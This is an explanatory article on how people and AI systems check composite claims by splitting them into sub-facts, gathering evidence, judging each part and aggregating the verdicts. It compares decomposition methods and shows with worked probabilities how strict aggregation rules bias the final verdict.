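# Composite fact-checking by people and AI: splitting a claim into sub-facts and checking each one

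## What is a composite claim, and what does checking one involve?

A composite claim is a statement that joins several facts, each of which can be checked separately. An example is the claim that the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are parties to it. The claim is true only if all three of these sub-facts are true. People checked it with help from an AI system in a study by He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, which calls the task composite fact-checking.

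Fact-checking means working out whether a written or spoken claim is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this by hand, and one claim can take them hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*. The time this takes is a large part of why researchers have tried to automate it.

In fact-checking, a claim is an assertion about the world that somebody could test against available evidence. "Cubist art is beautiful" doesn't qualify because it is subjective, and "I woke up at 7 am today" doesn't qualify because nobody could collect the evidence. Evidence is information from outside the claim, such as a passage of text, a table or an image, and retrieval is the search for it. The verdict is the label the checker gives the claim.

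Most automated systems assume that their source of evidence, such as Wikipedia or a search engine's results, is reliable. Their verdicts therefore show only whether a claim agrees with the source, which is why Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". The difference hardly matters for a claim as uncontroversial as the GATS one, but it matters a good deal when the source is wrong or out of date.

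### Who has to check such claims

Politicians often make composite claims. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs. Obama and Biden brought back nothing." PolitiFact rated the whole statement false, but its two parts were wrong in different ways. The first exaggerated a real gain, since manufacturing added about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic. The second denied a gain of 916,000 jobs under Obama and Biden, counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession.

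Platform moderators also encounter composite claims in posts. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes a scheme in which outside fact-checkers rate posts and Meta acts on the ratings, most severely for "False" and "Altered" and less severely for "Partly False". The rules in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* deal separately with posts that mix true and false key claims where the false ones do not predominate. FactCheck.org, a participating organisation, announced in *Our Partnership with Meta Is Ending* (2025) that Meta was ending its partnership with US fact-checkers.

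Answers from language models can also contain many claims. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and its answers can be fluent but wrong. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides 94 of these answers into 678 claims, about seven per answer, as test material for automatic fact-checkers. Even with software made for the job, the annotators needed 15 to 30 minutes for an answer of 50 to 150 words.

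### The GATS claim in four stages

Checking a composite claim has four stages: splitting it into sub-facts, finding evidence, judging each sub-fact and combining the judgements. Guo and colleagues start earlier, with choosing which claims are worth checking, and Wang and colleagues also include rewriting the faulty text after the verdict.

**Splitting** a claim into sub-facts, which researchers call decomposition, is mostly rewriting, so a language model can do it. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 within an existing method called ProgramFC. GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model typical of January 2024, when they collected their data. The model turned the GATS sentence into three shorter sentences. One was based on the words "created to extend", which refer back to "treaty" in the original and have no subject of their own, so the model put the agreement's full name in front. Rewriting a sub-fact so that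 it can be understood without the original claim is called decontextualisation.

**Finding evidence.** A search program can do this step instead of the language model. The system that He and colleagues used searched Wikipedia with BM25, a ranking formula that scores passages by how often the words of the query occur in them, and supplied three passages for each sub-fact. BM25 compares words, not meanings, which can matter even for a claim this simple. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013), an introduction to the agreement, describes all members as "signatories to the GATS", where the claim has "parties". A person sees at once that the two words match in meaning, but BM25 doesn't count them as a match, so the passage's rank depends on the other words it shares with the claim.

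Other systems search differently. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the whole claim is the search query, and Google Search returns the title and snippet of its top result. The language model then picks out the facts relevant to the claim and its sub-facts. For the GATS claim, one snippet would have to provide evidence for all three sub-facts, and a snippet about the treaty's purpose could easily leave out membership. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system of AI agents (programs that each handle one part of the job), in which one agent writes search queries and another looks for evidence.

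A system could also skip the search and have the language model answer from its training. But language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, and a person who doubted the answer would have no retrieved documents to check it against.

**Judging each sub-fact.** Whoever or whatever compares a sub-fact with the evidence is the verifier. In the system of He and colleagues this was a second language model, Flan-T5, which received a sub-fact together with its passages and returned an answer. A person can do the same by hand:

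- *The GATS is a treaty.* The European Commission's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* uses that very word. The opening of the WTO's introduction has "agreement", so a verifier with only that page would have to infer that an agreement which binds its member states is a treaty.
- *Its purpose was to extend the multilateral trading system to services.* The WTO writes that the agreement came out of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1993, and gives this purpose in almost the same words.
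- *All WTO members are parties to it.* Both organisations confirm this.

The last of these needs the most care to check because of the word "all". A single member outside the agreement would refute it, but a list of members inside the agreement would support it only if the list were complete. The same problem arose in building *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the collection of 87,026 claims from which the GATS claim comes. When a claim covers every entry in a row or column of a table, the annotators mark all of those cells as evidence. For the GATS claim, the WTO's general statement about its own members is enough evidence.

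**Combining the judgements.** An aggregation rule turns the labels on the sub-facts into a verdict on the claim. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* treats the claim as a conjunction, which in logical notation is

$$C = s_1 \land s_2 \land s_3,$$

where $C$ is the claim and each $s_i$ is a sub-fact. Aly and colleagues apply the same idea to evidence. A claim counts as supported only if the annotator finds evidence for every part of it. Evidence against one part is enough to refute it. If the annotator can reach neither result, the label is "not enough information".

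A language model can decide the verdict instead of a fixed rule. In Lin and colleagues' set-up, the model receives the original claim, the sub-facts and the evidence, and writes a justification and a verdict together. This method can handle claims that are not plain conjunctions, but nobody can recompute the verdict from the parts. The justification may help, but Guo and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation is not necessarily a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

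### What one verdict hides

Suppose somebody alters the GATS claim before it reaches the checker. One version has the agreement extending the trading system to farm goods. Another has only half of the WTO's members as parties. In a further case the wording is the original, but the search has turned up nothing about membership. Under the rule that Aly and colleagues use, the results are these:

| | Original claim | "Farm goods" version | "Half the members" version | Original claim, no evidence on membership |
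|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a treaty | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Purpose | supported | refuted | supported | supported |
| Membership | supported | supported | refuted | not enough information |
| **Whole claim** | **supported** | **refuted** | **refuted** | **not enough information** |

Both altered versions are refuted, but for unrelated reasons. An editor who sees only "refuted" cannot tell whether to correct the purpose, correct the membership, or discard the whole sentence, most of which is accurate.

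Combining the labels of several sub-facts into one verdict loses information. Three sub-facts with three possible labels each make $3^3 = 27$ combinations, of which 1 gives the verdict "supported", 7 give "not enough information", and 19 give "refuted". A reader can therefore infer every sub-fact's label from "supported", but "refuted" could come from any of 19 combinations. In 12 of those, at least one sub-fact is also labeled "not enough information", which the verdict doesn't show.

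The loss also makes a checking system harder to improve. Wang and colleagues object that many evaluations of automatic fact-checkers cover only the final verdict, which makes it hard to locate the step that failed. The repair depends on which step that was. If a system wrongly labels the original GATS claim as refuted, the splitting may have distorted a sub-fact, the search may have fetched the wrong passages, or the verifier may have misread the right ones.

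### False is not the same as unproven

The last column of the table differs from the two before it because it covers sub-facts that the evidence does not settle. A refuted sub-fact, by contrast, conflicts with the evidence. If the only passage at hand is the WTO's sentence about extending the trading system to services, it supports the sub-fact about purpose but contains nothing on who joined. The right label for the membership sub-fact is then "not enough information", even though the sub-fact is true. The label depends on the search as much as on the facts, so another ten minutes of looking might change it.

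*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), an earlier collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, already used the label "not enough info" alongside "supported" and "refuted". Wang and colleagues also use such a label when the evidence is too contradictory for a checker to resolve.

Composite claims make the distinction harder to keep, because evidence often bears on only one part. Wang and colleagues compare the claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX with a sentence that identifies him as CEO of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. To label the whole claim, they need an intermediate category, "partial support". Splitting the claim makes that category unnecessary, because the CEO sub-fact is supported and the founder and chief engineer sub-facts still lack evidence.

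Whether a claim counts as refuted or unproven depends partly on the instructions checkers follow, so two careful checkers can disagree about the same passage. Take the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a passage that describes her as a Colombian singer, with no mention of Canada. A Colombian could also hold Canadian nationality. Under FEVER's rules, annotators need explicit evidence to refute a claim, so they would label this one "not enough info". Aly and colleagues found that result unnatural, so they told annotators to mark a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, it would have misled them.

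It also matters whether the checker may decline to decide, which researchers call abstention. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could answer "Uncertain" at first if the documents didn't help, but their final answer had to be true or false. When a sub-fact remains unproven, a person who must give that kind of answer has to guess or rely on the AI.

### Relying on the AI's answer

Once an AI system offers verdicts, the person also has to judge whether to accept them. Reliance is what people do with the advice, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

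Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. For example, a reader with the WTO's introduction open correctly answers that all members are parties to the GATS, but changes her answer when the AI returns "false". He et al. call such advice "misleading", without implying that anyone intended to deceive.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Another reader vaguely remembers that some countries stayed out of the agreement and answers "false". The AI answers "true" and attaches the right passage, but he keeps his answer.

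Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. A reader relies on the AI appropriately if they accept its correct verdict that the GATS is a treaty and override its incorrect verdict on membership because the passage contradicts it. Both cases are needed to judge reliance, because a person who accepts every verdict does just as well while the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis do not consider such acceptance appropriate reliance, since the person is merely complying.

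Researchers count the errors in different ways. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, and counts over-reliance only when the person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. But a reader might believe from the start that some WTO members had stayed out, and the AI's wrong verdict might confirm her mistake. She accepted incorrect advice by the definition in Raees and Papangelis, but her case fits none of the four outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, because the AI gave her no reason to change her mind.

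## How is a claim split into sub-facts?

The GATS claim is easy to split because each of its three parts makes sense without the others. Many claims are harder to split because one part may contain a pronoun that refers to another part, or describe a person without naming them. Such a part can lose its meaning or take on a different one when it is separated from the rest of the claim. Splitting methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

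### Short statements of one fact each

Most current methods descend from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a way of measuring how accurate language models are when they write biographies. The input is a text and the output is a list of what Min and colleagues call atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A program first cuts the text into sentences. A language model, here OpenAI's InstructGPT, then receives each sentence with instructions and returns the sub-facts in it. ChatGPT's biographies had 4.4 of them per sentence on average. A verifier compares each sub-fact with Wikipedia, and the text's score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

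$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[K \text{ supports } a],$$

where $y$ is the text, $A_y$ is its list of sub-facts, $K$ is the source of evidence, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

One sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia listed three television programmes she had appeared in. It was split into eight sub-facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Leaving "She" instead of Garcia's name would be a serious problem in an open web search, but it mattered less here because the automatic checker searched only Garcia's Wikipedia page.

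When people reviewed InstructGPT's lists, they split sub-facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model split too finely more often than too coarsely. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same two steps and the assumption that every sub-fact counts equally. Other successors changed the splitting, mostly to restore the context that fine splitting removes. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reviews several of them. SAFE (2024) has a separate step that works out what pronouns and phrases such as "the company" refer to. VeriScore (2024) splits and fills in context with a single prompt, and keeps details of time and place with the fact they belong to.

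### Programs and questions

A plain list of statements has no order, which is a problem when one part must be answered before another can be checked. An example is the claim that Charles Russell directed a 1994 superhero fantasy film in which the host of the show that VJ Logan won appeared. The claim is true, but it doesn't name the film, the show or the host.

ProgramFC (2023), which He and colleagues used to split the GATS claim, has a language model write a short program. The input is the claim and the output is a sequence of commands, which the system runs in order. "Question" fetches a missing piece of information, "Verify" checks a statement, and "Predict" combines the results. Later commands can use earlier answers. A program that works for the Russell claim could look like this:

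1. Question: which superhero fantasy film did Charles Russell direct in 1994? (*The Mask*)
2. Question: which show did VJ Logan win? (*America's Most Smartest Model*)
3. Question: who hosted the show from step 2? (Ben Stein)
4. Verify: Charles Russell directed the film from step 1. (true)
5. Verify: the person from step 3 had a part in the film from step 1. (true)
6. Predict: the claim holds if steps 4 and 5 are both true.

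*BiDeV* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a program that went wrong at the first command. The program looked up the film's director, got the answer "Charles Russell", and then put that answer where the film's title belonged. The verifier then checked whether Charles Russell directed the film *Charles Russell*, and the verdict on the whole claim was "refuted".

That example comes from a paper promoting a rival method, so it can't be used to estimate how often ProgramFC fails. But it does show why such programs are fragile, because an answer in the wrong slot corrupts every later step that uses it.

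Other methods turn the claim into questions whose answers settle it. FOLK (2023) restates the claim as relations between named things and then generates follow-up questions. For the Russell claim, it treated Logan as the host of the show instead of its winner. Its question about which show Logan hosted got no answer, and the answer to its next question, whether Logan was in the film, was "no". The verdict was again "refuted".

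Questions can also fail when the system has read the claim correctly. Min and colleagues describe a model that turned the sub-fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect into the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" The expected answer was "architect", but the answer from the evidence was "vice president". Both were correct, but because they didn't match, the system marked the sub-fact as unsupported. When given retrieved passages, a verifier that judged statements as true or false scored 78.9 F1 on InstructGPT's biographies, compared with 65.3 for one that worked through questions. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.) The verifier was a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might account for a person having two jobs, though the question would still be broader than the claim required.

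Questions remain useful for political claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) notes that researchers have used them to bring out what a claim implies as well as what it states.

### Rewriting the claim before splitting it

BiDeV, a method by Liu, Sun and colleagues, also takes the whole claim as input, and fills in missing details before splitting it. In each of three rounds, a language model writes a question about something the claim leaves unnamed, a second model answers it from the evidence, and the first model rewrites the claim to include the answer. The first model then splits the rewritten claim into short statements.

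Their example is a claim about two novelists: the writer of *Horizon* is American, and she was younger than the author of *Dubin's Lives*. The rounds identify the first as Lois McMaster Bujold and the second as Bernard Malamud, born in 1914. The output is three sub-facts:

- Lois McMaster Bujold is American.
- Bernard Malamud was born in 1914.
- Lois McMaster Bujold was born after 1914.

The comparison "younger than" has turned into two statements about birth dates, which are much easier to look up.

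Liu, Sun and colleagues measured how much the splitting itself contributed by checking already rewritten claims in three ways. On claims that need four linked pieces of evidence, with the right evidence supplied, checking the rewritten claim whole scored 63.4, simple splitting scored 65.6, and splitting that also resolved pronouns and comparisons scored 70.6. So most of the gain came from how the model split the claim, at least when GPT-3.5 did the splitting and a small model did the checking.

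A weakness of the method is that it uses evidence to rewrite the claim before checking it. In the *Horizon* example, if the search returned the wrong author, the sub-facts would be about the wrong person. The final list wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't include "Bujold wrote *Horizon*". BiDeV's split of the Russell claim is safer because it includes the sub-facts that Logan won the show and that Stein hosted it, so the verifier checks both again.

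### Making each sub-fact stand alone

Decontextualisation is meant to give each sub-fact everything the search program and the verifier need, because they often receive it without the sentence it came from. This invented claim contains a pronoun, a date and a comparison: "Ana Ruiz succeeded Tom Hale as mayor of Milltown in 2019, and the following year she cut the town's debt by more than he had in any year."

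| Bad split | What is missing | Good split |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz became mayor in 2019. | Which town, and whom she succeeded | Ana Ruiz succeeded Tom Hale as mayor of Milltown in 2019. |
| She cut the debt the following year. | Who "she" is, whose debt, which year | Ana Ruiz cut Milltown's debt in 2020. |
| She cut it by more. | More than what | Ana Ruiz cut Milltown's debt by more in 2020 than Tom Hale did in any year as mayor. |

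The pronoun only needs to be replaced with a name. The date needs a small calculation, because "the following year" means 2020 only if the text has just mentioned 2019. The comparison needs the second item being compared, which may be in an earlier sentence or missing from the text. In TriQua, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger prompt the model to look for that item in the surrounding text and to add it only if it is there.

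Software can catch some of these problems. Tran and colleagues demonstrate this with a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and winning the Nobel Prize in 1921. The first split produces the sub-fact "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The list of sub-facts passes a check that every name in the original sentence appears somewhere in it, because "Albert Einstein" is in the other sub-fact. A separate check on each sub-fact detects the pronoun, and a repair rule replaces it with the name.

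The same system looks for near-duplicates and for sub-facts that contain two statements. Its rules reduced the share of these compound sub-facts by 47 to 100%, depending on the model and the test data. If the rules don't fix everything, the language model tries once to repair its own split. Tran and colleagues allow only one attempt because these repairs can create new compound sub-facts while removing old ones.

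An unresolved pronoun is easy to spot, but a sub-fact can also look complete when it lacks necessary context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give an example in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. A sentence describes a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. The splitter produces "John Smith supports government regulations", which drops the electric-vehicle context. If a search found that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, the verifier might call the sub-fact false even though the original sentence was true.

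A sub-fact can also seem incomplete when it isn't. For example, "the court" in a sub-fact about the halted Florida recount and Bush's presidency can only mean the U.S. Supreme Court.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether a sub-fact's missing context would change the verdict, rather than whether the sub-fact looks complete. A language model writes a second version of the sub-fact with as much context as possible. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately, and a verifier judges both to see whether the verdicts differ.

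In their tests with Google Search, the verdicts with and without the missing words differed for 11.5% of the sub-facts from Claimify, the splitting method they propose, and for 11.9 to 13.0% of those from three older methods. Some of these differences may be due to the searches, which can return different pages for the two versions by chance. Even so, missing words may affect the verdict on roughly one sub-fact in eight.

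### What makes a split good

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a split by three properties. Each sub-fact must follow from the source text (entailment), the sub-facts together must include everything checkable in that text (coverage), and each must be understandable on its own (decontextualisation).

Entailment and coverage correspond to the two directions of a logical equivalence. If $C$ is the claim and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are its sub-facts, an ideal split satisfies

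$$C \Rightarrow s_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_1 \land \dots \land s_n \Rightarrow C.$$

If the first condition fails, some sub-fact goes beyond the claim, and evidence against that sub-fact can lead a checker to reject a true claim. If the second fails, every sub-fact can be true even though the claim is false, because the list omits the false part.

Real text mixes facts with opinions, and a good split leaves the opinions out. For example, a sentence about the iconic American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes should yield the sub-facts that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. "The American flag is iconic" should be left out because no evidence could settle it.

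Metropolitansky and Larson's list omits the property *FActScore* started from, that each sub-fact should be as small as possible. They object that there is no natural place to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a statement about each state, but one could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Claimify was compared with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. DnD is a method that splits text and adds context in one prompt.

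| Method | Sub-facts that follow from the source | Checkable information captured | Sub-facts that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

The columns are not much use separately. VeriScore's sub-facts nearly always follow from the source, but it leaves out almost half of the checkable information, and a splitter that extracts less has fewer chances to make mistakes. DnD captures the most, but about one in nine of its sub-facts doesn't follow from the source.

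The differences in the last column are small. The pass rates there are also lower than you would expect from the share of unchanged verdicts, because a sub-fact also fails when its verdict is right but based on the wrong evidence.

These results call for some caution because Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the tests, and GPT-4o did both the splitting and most of the judging. They also checked samples by hand, and disagreed with the model on 5 of 80 judgements about whether a sub-fact followed from the source text.

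### How splits go wrong

Hu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, name four typical faults: lost context, ambiguity, splitting too finely, and changed meaning. John Smith's podcast is an example of lost context.

**Ambiguity** often starts in the claim itself. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader without the surrounding text can't tell who "they" are, which policy it is, or which year. The grammar can also be ambiguous. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If a splitter picks one reading without noting the ambiguity, the fact-check may test a claim the speaker never made.

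Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify around this problem. It takes a question and its answer as input and works through the answer one sentence at a time:

1. *Selection.* A language model discards sentences with nothing to check, and removes the uncheckable parts of mixed ones.
2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for phrases with more than one reading and decides whether a group of readers would probably agree on one, given the context. If so, it rewrites the sentence. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and goes no further with it.
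3. *Decomposition.* The model splits what remains into sub-facts and usually puts context it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets help anyone reviewing the split see which words the model added. But the second stage is strict. It removes an entire sentence if one phrase is unclear, including any parts that were clear.

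Even the good split of the Milltown claim might fail such a check, because "by more" could mean more money or a larger share of what the town owed, and the two readings could give different answers.

**Splitting too finely** produces sub-facts that are true but useless, which distorts any score that counts all sub-facts equally. For example, the version of the GATS claim in which only half of the WTO's members are parties has three sub-facts. Two are supported, so the claim scores 67%. Adding "The GATS exists" and "The WTO has members" raises the score to 80% without changing the claim.

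Fine splitting can also lose a fact. "Brazil and Argentina share a border" can't be split into one statement about Brazil and another about Argentina. TriQua prompts the model to keep such pairs together. The best size for a sub-fact may also depend on the verifier, and some recent splitters learn it from the verifier's results.

**Changed meaning** is harder to notice because the new sub-fact can read well. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about Stephen Miller that calls him the architect of Trump's immigration policies. The splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search then finds John Miller, who designs buildings, and the verifier marks the sub-fact as supported. The verdict happens to be right, because the original sentence is also supported, but the evidence is about the wrong man.

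Dropping a small word can also distort a claim. If the claim is that a drug "may" reduce pain, a sub-fact without "may" is stronger than the original. TriQua's prompt therefore tells the model to keep words like "may" and "not" inside the main statement. It also tells the model to keep the source of an opinion. A person can check "Critics described the movie as thrilling" but not "The movie was thrilling."

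### How often current splitters make these mistakes

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, examined the splits in their own system, which checks whether AI-written veterinary advice agrees with the passages it cites. Gemini 3 Flash did the splitting, and it could see the preceding text back to the last heading. The researchers picked 120 segments at random, most of them about a sentence long, and found faults in 11:

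- 5 in which the meaning had shifted slightly
- 3 that the model had not fully split
- 2 with an unresolved reference
- 1 with an uninformative sub-fact

They found no invented facts and no omissions, and considered most of the faults minor. To see whether the faults mattered, they corrected each bad split by hand and reran the rest of the system. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.07 in the faulty segments and 0.006 across all 120 segments.

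This is encouraging, but the sample is small and consists of fairly orderly professional text. With 120 segments, the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 16%. The small effect on the scores also depends on how the system calculates them. VetScore weights each sub-fact by the harm it could do if it were wrong and reports the share of the total weight that the evidence supports, so one distorted sub-fact usually changes only part of the score. If a system instead refutes the whole claim when any part fails, one distorted sub-fact can change the verdict.

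Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, tested whether decontextualisation should be a separate step. They used AI-written answers about videos, in which statements cite moments in the picture or sound, and compared the models' sub-facts with lists people had written for the same sentences. Working one sentence at a time, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.8 out of 100 when it first added the missing context and then split the sentence, 79.8 without decontextualisation, and 78.8 when it did both steps in one pass.

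Two other Gemini models showed the same pattern, gaining 2.3 and 2.4 points over no decontextualisation. The advantage was less reliable when the models split a whole answer at once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better there in a single pass.

A gain of about two points is modest, and the measure is crude because it only counts words that the model's sub-facts share with the human ones. Replacing "she" with a name raises the score if the annotator used the name too, while a correct paraphrase can lower it. Tran and colleagues point out that such measures don't count "large" and "big" as a match. The result therefore shows that a separate step brings the splits closer to what people write, but it doesn't show that the verdicts improve.

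### Keeping the context while splitting finely

Small sub-facts lose context, but when a large one is false, it is hard to tell which part is wrong. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger designed TriQua to avoid this trade-off. Their example is the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments."

RefChecker (2024) breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object. It turns this sentence into several triples, one of which is just (France, has population of, 64.5 million). A verifier could reject that triple after comparing it with a figure that is for another year or includes the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one sub-fact, which preserves the context, but the entire sub-fact counts as unsupported even if only the year is wrong.

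TriQua also starts from a triple but attaches the context to it as labelled details, which Liu, Thoma and Rettinger call qualifiers. In general form, a sub-fact is

$$\big((\text{subject}, \text{relation}, \text{object}),\ \{(q_1, v_1), \dots, (q_m, v_m)\}\big),$$

where each $q_i$ is a label such as "time" and each $v_i$ is its value, such as "2026". The population sentence becomes the triple about 64.5 million people with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. A simple statement such as "France is located in Europe" needs no qualifiers and remains a plain triple.

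The search query contains the triple and all its qualifiers, and the verifier judges them as a unit. If the unit is unsupported, the verifier also marks which piece is wrong. The pieces are separated only for scoring, with one point for the triple and one for each qualifier. If only the year is wrong, the population sentence gets 2 out of 3 instead of 0.

TriQua's scores were slightly closer to human scores than RefChecker's or VeriScore's. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, scored from 0 to 1, the average difference from human scores was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore.

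On longer answers about more abstract subjects, one of the two AI judges found that 98.5% of TriQua's sub-facts followed from the text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. But it found that 98.0% of VeriScore's sub-facts could be understood on their own, compared with 95.4% of TriQua's. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger suspect that VeriScore sometimes adds context that isn't in the text, which would make its sub-facts easier to understand alone but less likely to follow from the text. The other judge ranked the three methods in the same order as the first judge on both tests.

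TriQua can also be too strict, because a verifier that checks every qualifier has more chances to mark something wrong. Partial credit helps only when the result is a score. If the France sentence must be judged true or false, a wrong year still makes it false, but an editor can see that only the year needs correcting.

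## How do mistakes on sub-facts change the final verdict?

No verifier judges every sub-fact correctly, so the verdict on a composite claim depends on how the aggregation rule handles a few wrong labels. The strictest rule accepts a claim only if every sub-fact is judged true. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of small, cheap verifiers, uses this rule. According to *Reasoning-CV* (2025), so does FOLK, the question-writing method that misread the Russell claim.

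For a claim like the GATS one, this rule is logically correct. But the verifier will reject a true claim after wrongly marking just one part false, and will accept a false claim only after marking every part true, including the false ones.

### The strict rule leans towards "false"

Suppose a claim has $n$ sub-facts and the verifier judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Suppose too that the split is perfect and that every label is either true or false. If the claim is true, the rule gives "true" only when all $n$ judgements are correct:

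$$P(\text{verdict "true"} \mid \text{true claim}) = p^n.$$

Now let exactly one sub-fact be false. The rule wrongly gives "true" only if the verifier misses that sub-fact, which has probability $1-p$, and accepts the other $n-1$, which has probability $p^{n-1}$. In all other cases the verdict is "false":

$$P(\text{verdict "false"} \mid \text{one false sub-fact}) = 1 - (1-p)\,p^{n-1}.$$

With three sub-facts and $p = 0.9$, the first formula gives $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ and the second gives $1 - 0.1 \times 0.81 = 91.9\%$. The verifier is equally good at judging true and false sub-facts, but the checker as a whole is much worse on true claims. The gap grows with the number of sub-facts:

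| Sub-facts | Correct verdicts on true claims | Correct verdicts on claims with one false sub-fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 96.1% |

To recognise 90% of true claims, the verifier would have to judge each sub-fact correctly about 96.5% of the time if the claims have three sub-facts, and about 99% of the time if they have ten.

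This also means that a "true" verdict is more reliable than a "false" one, at least when true and false claims are equally common. If the checker judged 1,000 true claims and 1,000 claims with one false sub-fact, and every claim had three sub-facts, it would label 810 claims "true" and be wrong about 81 of them (10%). It would label 1,190 "false" and be wrong about 271 (23%).

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

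In that example, 19 of the 919 correct "false" verdicts are right only by luck, because the verifier accepts the false sub-fact and rejects a true one. With the "farm goods" version of the GATS claim, for instance, it might accept the wrong purpose but refute the claim because it mistakenly concludes that some WTO members are not parties. In the other 900 cases the verifier rejects the false sub-fact, though in 171 of them it also rejects at least one true one.

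A test of final verdicts alone would count all 919 as successes. But an editor who corrected every rejected sub-fact would introduce at least one new error in 190 of them, about one in five.

Real verifiers are rarely equally good at accepting true sub-facts and rejecting false ones. If they do these with probabilities $a$ and $b$ respectively, the two formulas become $a^n$ and $1-(1-b)\,a^{n-1}$. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split rumours from Twitter into sub-facts and had the language model Qwen3-14B label them. It labelled only 31% of the false sub-facts as false, a rough figure because the test data contained only about 20 of them.

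Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true sub-facts ($a = 0.9$) but rejects only 30% of false ones ($b = 0.3$). The strict rule, which calls a claim true only if every sub-fact is accepted, then recognises 72.9% of true claims with three sub-facts but catches only 43.3% of those with one false sub-fact. In nearly a third of the false claims it catches, the verifier has rejected only true sub-facts. So a verifier that accepts too many false sub-facts can reverse the strict rule's bias towards "false" verdicts.

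Bad splits can also push the verdict towards "true". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes errors in which the splitter left a statement with several parts whole, and the system then accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts. A sub-fact missing from the list has a similar effect, because nobody checks it. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people review GPT-3.5's splits of 700 Wikipedia claims and found that 7.7% of the splits had lost some of the claim's information.

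### Rules that forgive a mistake

Many verifiers give each sub-fact a score from 0 to 1 instead of a label. The strict approach is then to use the lowest score, but Kamoi and colleagues found this too sensitive to single mistakes by the splitter or the verifier. They used the harmonic mean instead:

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of sub-fact $i$. Low scores pull it down more than they pull down an ordinary average. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, use the same rule and count a claim as supported if $H$ is above 0.5.

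The rule becomes less strict as the number of sub-facts grows. If all but one of a claim's $n$ sub-facts score 1, the remaining one only has to score more than $1/(n+1)$ for the claim to pass. That threshold is 0.25 with three sub-facts and about 0.09 with ten, so a claim with many sub-facts can pass even though the verifier rates one of them as very probably false.

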